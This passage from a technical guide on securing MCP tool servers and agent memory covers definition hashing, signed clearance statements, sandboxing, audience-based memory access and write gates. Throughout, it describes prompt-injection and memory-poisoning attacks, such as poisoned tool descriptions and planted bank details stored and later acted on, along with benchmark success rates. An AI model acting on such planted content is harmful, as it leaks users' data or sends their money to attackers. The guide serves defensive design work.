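  "purpose": "Convert prices in the payment code",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "allowed_tools": ["convert_amount"],
  "definitions_sha256": "9b1e47..."
}
```

The exact address protects against servers whose names resemble that of a well-known server. Before approving a server, the firm should check whether anybody still maintains it, because the NSA notes that many popular MCP servers have been abandoned. If the firm installs the server itself, CoSAI advises verifying the maker's signature on the code and fixing the version of every component it depends on.

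A listing in a public registry does not replace this review. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 registered servers and found that the registry keeps no history of their tool definitions. The paper could therefore track changes in a server's advertised description or address, but not in what its tools do.

A register would have kept an unknown fact-of-the-day server away from the agent, but a reviewer might have approved the server because its first description was harmless.

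### Comparing definitions with a stored hash

To detect a later change, the firm can store a hash of the definitions it approved. InfoQ calls this manifest pinning and describes how a gateway can do it:

1. When the firm approves a server, the gateway takes the name, description and input schema of every tool.
2. It puts them in a fixed order, so that identical definitions always produce identical text.
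3. It computes a hash of the text and stores it.
4. When the server sends its definitions again, the gateway repeats the calculation.
5. If the hashes match, the gateway lets the definitions through. If they differ, it holds the new definitions for review.

The gateway should make this comparison every time it receives a tool list, before passing the list to the model. Checking only when the server restarts would miss changes made while it is running.

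The first version still needs a review, because a hash can detect later changes but not whether the original description was malicious. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a simple scanner that looked for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It caught only 20 of the 45 attacks and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, so a person should read the definitions too.

Honest servers also change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that, of the tools in the first versions it studied, developers had modified 32.5% and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest versions. InfoQ suggests sorting changes automatically and letting cosmetic ones through to prevent approval fatigue among reviewers. The firm should still review any new wording, even if it looks cosmetic, because the WhatsApp attack changed only the tool's description, not its name or inputs.

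The firm also shouldn't concentrate its checks on servers that have changed before. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that this approach leaves gaps. It recommends tying each approval to the approved content and checking all servers regularly.

A matching hash shows that the definitions are the same, but the code behind them may be different. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, includes servers that add a back door without changing their tools' definitions, and servers that install a malicious update to a component. Version numbers may not reveal a change either. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same test inputs to tools on 16 servers. From day 22 onwards, seven tools behaved differently than at the start, although every server still reported its original version. Such changes can be innocent, but neither check would reveal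 them to the firm.

### Signed statements of clearance

A server's web certificate proves that the host has reached the right address, and OAuth establishes what the user may do there. Neither shows whether the firm has approved the server for its agents, or how sensitive the data may be under that approval. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a signed statement that records both. Metere works for Enclawed, whose agent gateway already uses the system, and developed it so that an agent could safely use Google's mail, calendar and file servers.

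The server publishes the statement at a fixed web address. For the firm's memory server, it might contain:

```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "example.memory",
  "publisher": "example-firm",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "clearance": "confidential",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["memory.example.com"],
  "signerKeyId": "example-firm-2026",
  "signature": "mF3xQ0..."
}
```

The signature covers all the other fields. The signer must hold a private key that the agent's host trusts. The signer can be, for example, the firm's administrator or an outside company whose key the administrator has added. The host stores the matching public keys and the clearance levels each key may approve. In the strict edition of the gateway, the host locks this list at start-up so that nobody can add a key while it runs.

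When the host connects to the server, it fetches the statement and makes these checks in order:

1. The statement is for an MCP server.
2. It has a signature and names the signing key.
3. The host trusts that key.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The key may approve the stated clearance level.
6. The signature matches the contents.
7. The clearance is high enough for the data the agent will send.
8. The server's address is on the statement's list, if it has one.

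A supplier's key might be valid only for the "internal" level, so the supplier couldn't approve its own server for Ben's confidential notes. Any failed check blocks the connection in the strict edition, while the open edition warns the host and lets it decide.

On each tool call, the host checks the clearance again and compares the tool's name with the firm's list for that server. If the name isn't on the list, the host refuses the call before sending anything. Each entry in the host's log includes a hash that links it to the entries before it, so an auditor can detect a deleted or altered entry.

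Metere tested the system with disguised tool names and with invalid statements. The disguises included a second command after a permitted name, letters that look alike and invisible characters. The invalid statements included some with no signature, an expired key or a clearance level that someone had raised after signing. Metere then had a language model, Llama 3.2, generate many more of both:

| Test | Distinct inputs | Result |
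|---|---|---|
| Tool names in the test suite | 31 disguised names | All refused, with nothing sent to the server |
| Statements in the test suite | 2 valid, 12 invalid | Both valid ones accepted, all 12 others refused |
| Tool names from Llama 3.2 | 27,025 | All refused, with nothing sent to the server |
| Forged statements from Llama 3.2 | 14,378 | All refused |

The large test counts add less evidence than they seem to, because the host accepts only exact matches and so refuses a thousand variants of a name for the same reason it refuses one. Metere acknowledges that Llama could not produce a valid signature because it had no trusted private key. The tests did find a bug in an earlier version, which didn't properly tie a statement to the server's address, and Metere fixed it.

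The system also worked with Google's real Gmail server, allowing a listed tool and blocking an unlisted one. Google doesn't publish a signed clearance statement, so for Gmail the host skips that check and relies on Enclawed's own signed connector and the list of tools. The Gmail case prompted the design, but it supports the tool list more than the statement.

### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that a trusted key holder approved a server for a certain level of data, but not that the server behaves well. The operator of an approved currency server could still copy every input or return false exchange rates. Metere leaves such misuse of permitted tools to other controls.

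The statement doesn't include the tool definitions either, so an approved server could change a description and keep a valid signature. The firm still needs the stored hash. It may also have trouble withdrawing an approval quickly. Keys can have an expiry date, but Metere leaves two other features for future work: expiry dates for individual statements and a way to revoke stolen keys.

An uncompromised server can also return dangerous content. The firm's memory server might have a valid signature and still return the stranger's false download address, because the mail assistant stored it there. CoSAI recommends signatures on returned documents where servers support them. These signatures would prove where a document came from, but not that its contents are true or safe to follow.

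To verify the server's code, CoSAI suggests running it in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields a running program even from the machine's operator. The server can then prove which code is running there, and the client can refuse to connect if that code isn't the approved version. This would detect that the program had been replaced, but not a flaw in the approved version.

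Metere's proposal is a draft on the agenda of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) security group. MCP's *Security Charter* lists how to handle changes after approval as an open question, with nobody yet leading the work.

### Sandboxing

A sandbox limits what a program can reach on the machine where it runs. This matters most for local servers, which usually run with the user's permissions. If Ana installed the currency converter on her laptop, it could normally read any file she can, including saved credentials. With a sandbox, the firm could restrict the converter to its own folder.

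The NSA recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's controls, such as AppContainer on Windows or AppArmor on Linux. Developers often package servers in containers, but CoSAI warns against treating these as a strong security boundary and suggests adding a stricter sandbox such as gVisor. In tests by InfoQ's engineer, starting a fresh isolated environment added 50 to 200 milliseconds to each call, which users may notice in an interactive assistant but not in a nightly summary.

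Sandboxing wouldn't have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the malicious server's description reached the model through the normal channel. The server didn't need to read a file or run a command.

### Limits on outgoing connections

The firm can also restrict where a server may send data. The NSA recommends routing outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy that permits only particular addresses and methods. A currency converter on the firm's own machine might need to reach only one exchange-rate service. If an attacker took over the converter, the proxy would block an attempt to send data anywhere else.

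InfoQ's engineer found these lists manageable because most of the team's servers used three to five internal services and one or two outside ones. Each list needs updating when its server gets a legitimate new destination. It should also allow only the internal addresses the server needs. The article's sample rule allows encrypted web connections to a whole range of internal addresses, so an intruder on that server could still try many other machines.

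These limits work only on servers the firm runs. If another company hosts the currency converter, the firm can control what its own agents send to the converter, but not where that company then sends the data. The limits also wouldn't have helped in the WhatsApp case, because the data left through WhatsApp's server, which had to connect to WhatsApp to work.

### Signing individual messages

MCP relies on Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, to protect remote messages in transit. TLS prevents outsiders from reading or altering them, but only between the two ends of a connection. Because the proxy decrypts each call, the memory server can't use TLS to check whether the proxy changed it.

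The message signatures that the NSA suggests would reveal a change. With an expiry time and data that exposes repeated messages, a protected call could work like this:

1. Ana's host adds an expiry time and a random number to the call, then signs everything together.
2. The memory server checks the signature with the host's public key.
3. It refuses the call if the time has passed or if it has already received that number.

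The last check matters because a copied message can do harm even if nobody has altered it. Suppose Ana's host once sent a call that set the delivery address to the firm's old office. Someone who captured the decrypted call at the proxy could send it again after the firm moved. The signature would still be valid, but the memory server would refuse the call because it had expired. If the copy arrived before the call expired, the server would detect it by its repeated random number.

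The memory server can sign its replies too, so the host can detect a memory that someone altered in transit. Unlike TLS protection, a signature can stay with a stored message, which lets an investigator check it months later. But signing doesn't hide the contents, so the firm still needs TLS.

Signing messages causes problems when a proxy has a good reason to change them. Cloudflare's portal, for example, removes its prefix from the tool name before forwarding a call, which would invalidate a signature that covered the name. The firm would have to leave such fields unsigned or trust the portal to check the original signature and add its own.

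Both sides also have to use the same format. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one that signs messages and tool definitions and detects repeated calls, but it is an individual's draft and not a standard. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification also includes message signing. Until a common format exists, the firm could start by signing only the calls that change or delete memories, between its own memory server and the hosts it controls.

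## Who may read each memory

The memory server has to check, for each memory, whether everyone who will see the answer may read it, because rules about tool calls can't keep one user's salary notes out of another user's search results.

An agent's answer can reach more people than the one who asked. In *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, Kolhe (2026) describes a chief financial officer's agent in a shared Slack channel. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget. The agent fetches salary schedules, which the officer may read, and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to the whole channel. An access token can't prevent this, because it identifies the caller and not the other people in the channel. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells products for this problem.

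### Separate stores and filtered searches

According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current multi-agent frameworks either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent its own store, so agents can't learn from each other. Separate stores would stop Ben from reading Ana's notes, but the firm would have to copy the test command into each one. If each conversation had its own store instead, and Ben learned in a group chat when the hosting bill is due, his assistant couldn't find the date when he asked privately.

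The firm could instead keep one store and tag each memory with a user. But a memory tagged "Ben" might come from a private talk with Ana or from a ten-person channel. Liu (2026) points out in *Authorization Before Context* that the two can't be told apart by such a tag.

A tag also can't restrict access unless the server applies it to every search. *Cross-agent memory sharing*, Neo4j's documentation for its memory product, warns that one of the product's message searches accepts a session identifier but doesn't filter the results by it.

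With a shared store, the server can filter before or after it ranks the matches. Suppose it takes the 20 best matches for Ben's question about money, and 18 belong to other people. If it filters after ranking, Ben gets two results, even if other memories he may read ranked just below the top 20. Chronis, Caminal and colleagues (2025) explain the trade-off in the slides for their tutorial *Filtered Vector Search*. Taking more candidates makes it more likely that enough will pass the filter, but wastes work if most of them pass. Filtering first avoids the shortage, but can be slow when the filter lets most of the store through.

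OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission system, describes two ways to do the check. The program can check each candidate separately, or get a list of everything the user may read and keep only the candidates on it. Either way, the server should do the filtering, because a caller with a different program can skip any filtering left to the agent's host.

Removing private details from the agent's answer comes too late, because the model has already read them and could have passed them to another tool.

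### A rule based on who was present

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, sets the permitted readers when the server stores a memory. They are the people and agents who took part in the conversation it came from. Liu calls them the memory's audience, which is unrelated to a token's audience. The basic rule is:

```
V(C) ⊆ Aud(m)
```

Here `C` is one turn of a conversation, `V(C)` is the set of people and agents who will see that turn, and `Aud(m)` is the set of permitted readers of memory `m`. The symbol `⊆` means that everyone in the first set is also in the second. A memory may therefore enter the model's context only if everyone who will see the turn may read it.

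The server applies the rule before ranking, so a forbidden memory can't take a permitted one's place in the results. It checks again for every call to the model, including retries. If someone joins a channel, the next call uses a list of viewers that includes them.

Suppose the firm's accountant, Carla, shares a chat channel with Ana and Ben. The memory server might hold these memories:

| Memory | Where it came from | Permitted readers |
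|---|---|---|
| The firm's delivery address | Ben stored it as public | Anyone |
| The hosting bill is due on the 15th | The channel | Ana, Ben, Carla |
| A customer is withholding $4,000 over a bug | A talk between Ana and Ben | Ana, Ben |
| Notes for Ana's salary review | Ana alone with her assistant | Ana |
| The lowest settlement Ben would accept | Ben alone with his assistant | Ben |

When Ben privately asks his assistant about money, it can find everything except Ana's notes. If he asks in the channel, Ana, Ben and Carla can all see the answer, so only the delivery address and the hosting bill pass the check.

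The list of viewers has to come from the chat or mail service. Ben's token identifies only Ben, so the host would have to send the memory server the channel's member list. The model must not supply the list, because planted text could cause it to leave Carla out.

Liu designed the rule for a personal agent whose one owner may read every memory. The firm has two users with private memories, so the example does not assume that one person may read every memory.

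### Summaries made from several memories

The summariser's notes need permitted readers too. Liu allows four options for anything made from several memories:

| Option | Who may read the result | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Each summary has the readers of its own sources | The sources can stay separate |
| Intersect | Only people who may read every source | The summary has to combine them |
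| Grant | The readers above, plus a group that someone approves | A person decides to share this summary |
| Suppress | Nobody | The sources are uncertain, or one is available only through a grant |

The best default is for the summariser to split its notes by who may read the source memories. It could write one note from the memories that all three people may read and another from those that only Ana and Ben may read, using a separate model call for each.

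An overview of the month's payments, however, has to combine the hosting bill with the money the customer is withholding. Its permitted readers are the intersection of the two sets:

```
{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben}
```

Carla can't read the overview, but she can still find the hosting bill. If the summariser also used Ana's salary notes, only Ana could read the result, and Ben would lose an overview that was mostly about shared business. Adding Ben's settlement figure as well would leave no readers. Under Liu's original model, the owner would always remain a reader, but the firm would have to split the overview or do without it.

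The program that runs the summariser must record which memories it gave to the model. Liu doesn't let the model name its own sources, because it might omit one. This can restrict a summary more than necessary. If the model reads Ana's notes but uses nothing from them, the summary is still for Ana only.

If the server has no record of a summary's sources, it can't compute the intersection. Liu's earlier system had this problem with summaries in a knowledge graph (a database of people, things and the links between them), so it showed those summaries only to the owner.

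### Sharing a memory later

Carla may need Ben's settlement figure for a forecast. Ben can share it with a grant, which adds a second permitted group, Ben and Carla, to that one memory. The full rule is then:

```
V(C) ⊆ A   for at least one A in {Aud(m)} ∪ Grants(m)
```

The server compares the viewers with each group separately and never merges the groups. If Ben later makes another grant for himself and Ana, his assistant may use the figure in a conversation with either woman, but not in the channel with both, because Ben never approved that group.

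A summary doesn't inherit grants from its sources. If it did, Carla might keep reading the figure in a summary after Ben had withdrawn the grant. A withdrawal takes effect from the next model call, though Carla will remember what she has already read.

An authenticated person must approve each grant for a particular memory, so text in an e-mail can't create a grant. The text could still prompt the assistant to ask Ben for one, and people tend to approve such requests.

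### When the viewers are unknown

Sometimes the host can't determine who will see an answer, for example because an e-mail copies an unfamiliar address or the member list is out of date. The server then treats the answer as if anyone could see it and provides only public memories. It also refuses to store new memories from the conversation, because it would have to guess who may read them.

Liu tested this fallback and three alternatives on missing, outdated, conflicting and forged identities:

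| What the server does when an identity is uncertain | Forbidden memories exposed | Permitted memories lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as normal | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
| Provides public memories only | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
| Holds the memory back until someone settles the identity | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |
| Shows the memory only to the owner until then | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |

The numbers are small and come from constructed cases, but they suggest that a firm with unreliable member lists would lose many useful results and might be tempted to turn the fallback off.

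### The test on 10,000 histories

For the main experiment, Liu generated 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. The questions had answers in memories that the viewers were permitted to read. Liu also added up to eight distractors, which were similar facts about other people. In the table, recall is the share of the needed memories that appeared in the first five results, with all eight distractors present:

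| Method | Contexts with a forbidden memory | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store without reader rules | 82,266 of 100,000 (82%) | 67.4% |
| Separate store for each conversation | 0 of 60,000 | 74.0% |
| Filtering after ranking | 0 of 60,000 | 97.2% |
| Checking before ranking | 0 of 200,000 | 97.2% |

The last row combines two versions of Liu's design, one using a simple database and the other a graph. The rule guarantees their zero, so that result mainly confirms that the code applied the rule correctly. The gain in recall is more informative. On one type of question, recall in the shared store fell from 97.4% without distractors to 61.6% with eight, because facts about other people took the available places. When the check ran before ranking, recall stayed at 97.4%.

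Filtering after ranking did just as well because the server took 20 candidates, more than the eight distractors could fill. The result might be different in a store with hundreds of memories about money. The experiment also ranked memories by keywords, while many memory servers compare texts by meaning. Those servers use indexes that search only part of the store, and filters can reduce recall in such indexes.

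Recall here counts only memories that the rule permits, so it doesn't measure a problem the firm would notice. If a supplier e-mails Ben a new address, Ana's assistant can't find it until Ben shares it, because Ana wasn't part of that conversation. Liu accepts some of this overblocking because a system that guessed what else people are allowed to know could leak information.

The study didn't establish its joint hypothesis, which required the design to have good recall and to reduce answers that gave a fact about the wrong person. The shared store produced only seven such answers in 9,984, too few for the planned statistical test, and Liu's two versions produced none in almost as many. A test that Liu hadn't planned in advance favoured the design. AI models graded all the answers that weren't exact matches, without an independent check.

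### What the guarantee depends on

Liu's guarantee holds only if the server identifies people correctly. If it mistakes Carla's address for one of Ana's, it will give Carla the salary notes and record the decision as correct.

Every route from the store to the model, including searches, direct lookups, graph queries and summaries, also has to apply the rule. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) describe what happens when a route doesn't, based on their tests of MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them work on. MemClaw divides a customer's agents into groups and can make each memory visible to one agent, one group or the whole organisation.

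The researchers stored secrets and had 24 agents search for them. In 72 of 164 cases (44%), the search returned a secret the agent wasn't entitled to see. These searches used a key for the whole organisation and relied on the server to limit the results to the agent's own group, which it did only partly. A separate test found no leaks in 80 searches by agents from other groups, so the rate may depend heavily on the set-up.

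Direct lookup had a clearer flaw. An agent with its own key could use a memory's identifier to fetch it from another group, even without permission to read that group's memories. The service identified the agent correctly, but the lookup code checked only that the memory belonged to the same organisation. The company fixed this the next day, and the service then refused all 36 repeat attempts. It now replies "not found", as Liu's system does, so a caller can't learn that a forbidden memory exists.

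Liu's rule limits where planted text can spread, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection. Only Ben and the stranger would be allowed to read the stranger's false download address, so Ana's coding assistant wouldn't find it. The attack would still work if the stranger wrote to both Ana and Ben, or if Ben shared the address because it looked useful. Ben's own assistant could act on it in any case.

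### Access graphs and roles

Other systems let an administrator decide who may read what, instead of relying on who was present. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, use two access graphs, which are lists of links that can change over time. One links users to the agents they may use, and the other links agents to resources such as databases. When agent `a` serves user `u` at time `t`, it may read memory `m` if:

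```
Agents(m) ⊆ Agents(u, t)   and   Resources(m) ⊆ Resources(a, t)
```

A user can read a memory only if they have access to every agent that helped create it and the agent they are using has access to every resource used to create it. If Ben isn't allowed to use the coding assistant, he can't read the memories it created from the repository. If the firm later gives him access to the assistant, he can read those memories without anyone relabelling them.

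These graphs would also let Ben read what a shared agent had learned from Ana, so each user has a private store as well. In tests with overlapping questions from five users, sharing memories reduced calls to outside resources by up to 61% compared with separate stores. But a language model removed sensitive details before storing memories, and the researchers acknowledge that it can break the rules by mistake.

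*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines permissions with a record of each memory's sources. It filters memories before ranking them, and only readers with access to all of a derived memory's sources may read it. If no reader has access to all of them, only the agent that wrote the memory may read it. For example, a note combining Ana's and Ben's private memories would be visible only to the summariser that wrote it, so the note would be safe but useless to Ana and Ben.

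In a test of 2,700 synthetic tasks with a small language model, task success rose slightly without the permission filter, from 94.96% to 96.00%, but every observed unauthorised read succeeded. The private records helped the agents, and a later check on their actions stopped most misuse. A firm that measured only completed tasks would therefore think the system had improved. A simpler method, which checked each memory's own labels but not its sources, allowed 43% of unauthorised reads. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark of existing memory systems, similarly found that none of the methods tested reliably combined useful answers with access control and deletion.

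Roles are simpler to manage. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), owners control a shared workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can load and query it. This suits a project whose members may all see the same material, but it can't hide individual memories in the workspace from a particular viewer.

Roles can also let a manager's agent read summaries of a developer's work but not the code. Liu's intersection rule would forbid that unless someone granted access to each summary. The rule would also be inconvenient for new employees, who weren't present when the firm's existing memories were stored. With an access graph or a role, the firm could give them the relevant history on their first day, but a single wrong link could expose just as much to the wrong person.

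## Poisoned memories and controls on writing

Read permissions limit who can find a memory, but they don't ensure that it is true. Suppose a stranger posing as the firm's hosting company e-mails Ben to say that the company has a new bank account for all future payments. The mail assistant stores the account number in memory. When the next hosting bill arrives, the assistant looks up the number and prepares a payment to the stranger.

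The mail assistant stores the memory with its own token, and the firm's policy allows this, so every identity check passes, as with the false download address. The assistant may not have needed a planted command to note a supplier's new bank details, because Ben would want it to do so if the e-mail were real.

### Four routes into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four routes by which outside text gets into an agent's long-term memory:

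| Route | What starts the write | What decides the content | Example at the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The text itself | An e-mail tells the assistant to remember a new account |
| Standing save policy | Anything the agent reads, if its system prompt tells it to save useful facts | The model's judgement | The assistant notes the account without being told to |
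| Summarising a full context | The context reaches its size limit, or the session ends | The summarising prompt and the model | A long e-mail thread becomes a short note that includes the account |
| Turning experience into a procedure | The agent completes a new kind of task or recovers from an error | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable | A procedure for paying suppliers now takes the account from the latest e-mail |

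Only the first route needs a command, so a firm that taught its assistant to ignore commands in e-mails would leave the other three open. Summarising is particularly hard to control. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that every long session requires it, even if the agent has no memory server, and that the summary doesn't preserve which text came from where. Poisoned procedures can do the most damage because they directly determine what the agent does. Some agents also revise a procedure after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as validated, including any planted step.

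### The MPBench results

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attacks of six kinds, and ran it on two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES. Each test has two sessions. In the first, the agent does an ordinary task with material that contains a planted message, and the researchers check whether the message is now in the agent's memory. In the second, the user makes a related request, and the researchers check whether the message affects the agent's answers or actions.

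In the table, "stored" is the share of attacks that reached memory, and "used" is the share of those that affected the second session.

| Attack | Route | OpenClaw: stored / used | HERMES: stored / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | Explicit instruction | 18.3% / 44.2% | 42.7% / 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect when the user gives a common reply such as "yes" | Explicit instruction | 67.9% / 13.8% | 76.0% / 92.8% |
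| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | Summarising | 45.1% / 11.3% | 85.2% / 69.9% |
| False fact | Save policy | 8.3% / 5.9% | 64.5% / 42.1% |
| False record of a past success | Save policy | 31.7% / 11.7% | 73.3% / 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a task that becomes a procedure | Experience | Not applicable | 58.3% / 61.7% |
| Average | | 34.3% / 17.4% | 66.7% / 64.7% |

Across the two agents, an average of 50.46% of attacks were stored in memory, which the paper calls the attack success rate. An average of 41.05% of those stored were later used, which it calls the retrieval success rate. Neither figure is the chance that an attack works from start to finish, because the second leaves out attacks that never reached memory. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

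Much of this gap comes from how the two agents are designed. HERMES has a looser save policy, summarises sooner, and loads its stored memory into the context at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. A firm can therefore reduce its risk by choosing an agent that saves less and searches its memory only when needed, though that agent will also remember fewer useful things.

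Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, and other models may behave differently. In the e-mail, Slack and web tests, the researchers labelled the planted material as untrusted outside data. An ordinary mail tool may not include that warning, so the rates in practice could be higher.

### Prompt-injection detectors

Dash and colleagues also tested four defences designed to catch prompt injection. The last two columns separate attacks with a recognisable pattern, such as a command or a repeated claim, from attacks that read like ordinary facts or records:

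| Defence | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Caught, with a pattern | Caught, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

The researchers then retrained or adapted PIGuard, CommandSans and PromptArmor to detect memory poisoning. PIGuard's detection rate rose to 47.7% and CommandSans's to 61.0%, while PromptArmor's fell to 61.6%. CommandSans improved most on false alarms, which dropped to 8.7%.

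PromptArmor used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, and a current model might catch more. But a stranger's account number looks just like the hosting company's, and no detector can tell from the text alone whether the company sent it. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend applying controls when the agent writes to memory.

### Separate permission to write

The firm's policy already prevents the mail assistant from changing existing memories, so the false account can't replace the one Ben entered. But the false account can still be stored alongside Ben's, and a search may return both. The firm can also require a separate permission to save procedures.

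These limits don't solve the problem for the mail assistant, because learning from mail is part of its job. The firm could give it permission to propose memories but not to write them. *AGATE* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for protected memory files, in which the system turns an agent's write into a draft and an operator decides whether to make it final.

### Provenance from the server

To treat outside text differently, the memory server needs provenance, a record of where each memory came from. For the stranger's e-mail, it might store:

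```json
{
  "id": "m_5120",
  "text": "Ben confirmed the hosting company's new account, 4471-2208.",
  "written_by": "mail-assistant",
  "sources": ["email:8812"],
  "trust": "outside",
  "status": "quarantined",
  "expires": "2027-01-04"
}
```

The model writes only the text. Here it has repeated the stranger's claim that Ben confirmed the change, but the claim has no effect on the other fields. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with the same separation. The system records a confirmation only when the user gives one in the interface, and it ignores words such as "user-confirmed" in the memory.

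The server can fill in the mail assistant's identity from its token, but it has no access to the model's context. The assistant's host has to supply the list of e-mails and memories in that context. If the list is missing, the server should assume the lowest level of trust.

As with permitted readers, such a list can include sources the model didn't use. *MemLineage* (2026) instead estimates how strongly each source influenced a new memory. This is more precise, but the estimate can be wrong.

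Agents also need to record when information expires. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier document with payment details that are valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the details without the date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to the old account.

The labels need as much protection as the memories. When Xu and colleagues randomly deleted provenance from 20% of records, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate, confirmed actions that went through fell to 81%. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded.

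### Quarantine and approval

A server can rewrite or quarantine a suspicious memory instead of simply storing or rejecting it. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) can allow, rewrite, quarantine or reject a proposed memory. A quarantined memory stays in the store, but agents can't use it. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) is stricter and refuses any write that comes from untrusted tool content or from the model's own narration. This rule would block the stranger's account, but it would also block a real supplier's new one.

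In *TRACE* (2026), searches can still return quarantined records, marked as quarantined. This lets an agent distinguish an unproven claim from one nobody has made, but it relies on the model to handle marked records appropriately. The system also re-evaluates a record when relevant evidence arrives, so that useful facts don't stay in quarantine forever.

Someone has to decide what leaves quarantine. People often approve requests without reading them, so each request should show the exact value and its source. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole system around this approval step. A separate model with no tools searches the untrusted memories and gives the main agent a handle instead of the text. The main agent can plan with the handle but can't read the value or use it in a sensitive call until a person or another model confirms it.

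The researchers give a computer-checked proof that an untrusted value can't reach a sensitive tool without this confirmation. The proof doesn't cover whether the confirmation was wise. After one approval, the agent can use the same value with the same tool again without asking. If Ben approves the stranger's account for payments once, later payments to it also go through.

### No gain of trust through summarising

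The labels are useless if they disappear when the summariser rewrites a memory. Xu and colleagues call this provenance laundering. In their example, a web page tells the agent to resume a workflow, and the summary records this as the user's habit. In one test with a small model, only 8% of attacks led to a harmful action, but 99% of the summaries presented outside text as the user's history or as something equally trustworthy.

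The remedy is to give every derived memory the lowest trust of its sources:

```
trust(summary) = min(trust(source 1), ..., trust(source n))
```

Rewording can't raise this value. Only a recorded event, such as Ben's confirmation, can.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) applies the same rule to tools. If a trusted tool repeats an attacker's text, its output is still untrusted. Agreement among several untrusted memories doesn't count as confirmation, since one attacker could have planted them all.

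Louck tested these three kinds of laundering on eight models. The attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and just as often when the defence scored the content of each memory. A defence that followed links between memories let 47% through, because summarising could break the links. Louck's own system, which ties trust permanently to a memory's origin, let none through. Louck wrote his own versions of the competing defences, so the originals might do better.

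The minimum rule can also mark good information as untrusted. If the summariser combines the account Ben entered with the one from the e-mail, the whole note becomes untrusted. Xu and colleagues avoid this by tracking each claim separately. The firm's summariser could instead write separate notes for trusted and untrusted material, as it already does for memories with different readers.

### What an untrusted memory may authorise

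Tracking the provenance of memories lets the firm keep a doubtful memory for reference while preventing agents from acting on it. In the system by Xu and colleagues, an agent may use outside memories to look something up, but it needs a memory that the user has confirmed to make a payment, send a message or change a password.

Louck calls this origin-bound authority. Before a payment, the system checks whether an untrusted memory supplied the account number. If so, the payment can go ahead only if two independent trusted sources, such as an internal register and the bank, confirm the account, or if the user has just authorised that exact payment. The authorisation works once and becomes void if anyone changes the account or the amount.

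Across 4,032 trials, Louck's system let no harmful action through, while undefended agents carried one out in 31% of trials. Agents completed ordinary tasks equally often with and without it. The absence of harmful actions follows largely from the design, because the tests assume the system knows where every memory came from. The system also doesn't stop an agent from repeating a false memory in an answer. For example, if Ben asks the agent for the hosting company's account and then makes the payment himself, the check never runs.

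### A write gate for the firm

The firm could combine these controls in a write gate, a check that the memory server runs on every new memory. Trust rises from "unknown" through "outside" and "trusted tool" to "user":

```
store(text, caller, sources):
    if caller may not store memories:
        refuse

    if sources are missing:
        trust = unknown
    else:
        trust = lowest trust among sources

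    if trust is "user" or "trusted tool":
        status = active
    else if text gives an instruction,
         or conflicts with an active memory,
         or contains an account, web address or password:
        status = quarantined
    else:
        status = active, for information only

    save text with caller, sources, trust, status, expiry
```

The stranger's invoice instruction would go through it like this:

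1. The mail assistant calls `store_memory` with the new account. It has permission, so the gate continues.
2. The host lists e-mail 8812 as a source. The e-mail came from outside the firm, so the gate sets the trust to "outside".
3. The text contains an account number and conflicts with the account Ben entered, so the gate quarantines it.
4. At two in the morning, the summariser searches the day's memories. The server doesn't return the quarantined one, so it can't get into a summary.
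5. The next bill arrives. The mail assistant finds only Ben's account and prepares the payment to that.
6. Ben sees a request with both account numbers and the sender's address. He phones the hosting company on a number he already had, learns that nothing has changed, and rejects the memory.

The test in step 3 may need a language model to detect instructions and conflicts, and it will sometimes miss one. The memory would then be active for information only. Any summary made from it would also have "outside" trust, and a payment would still need Ben's confirmation. The attack succeeds if Ben approves the payment without checking, or if he checks by phoning the number in the stranger's e-mail.

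### Filters that judge one memory at a time

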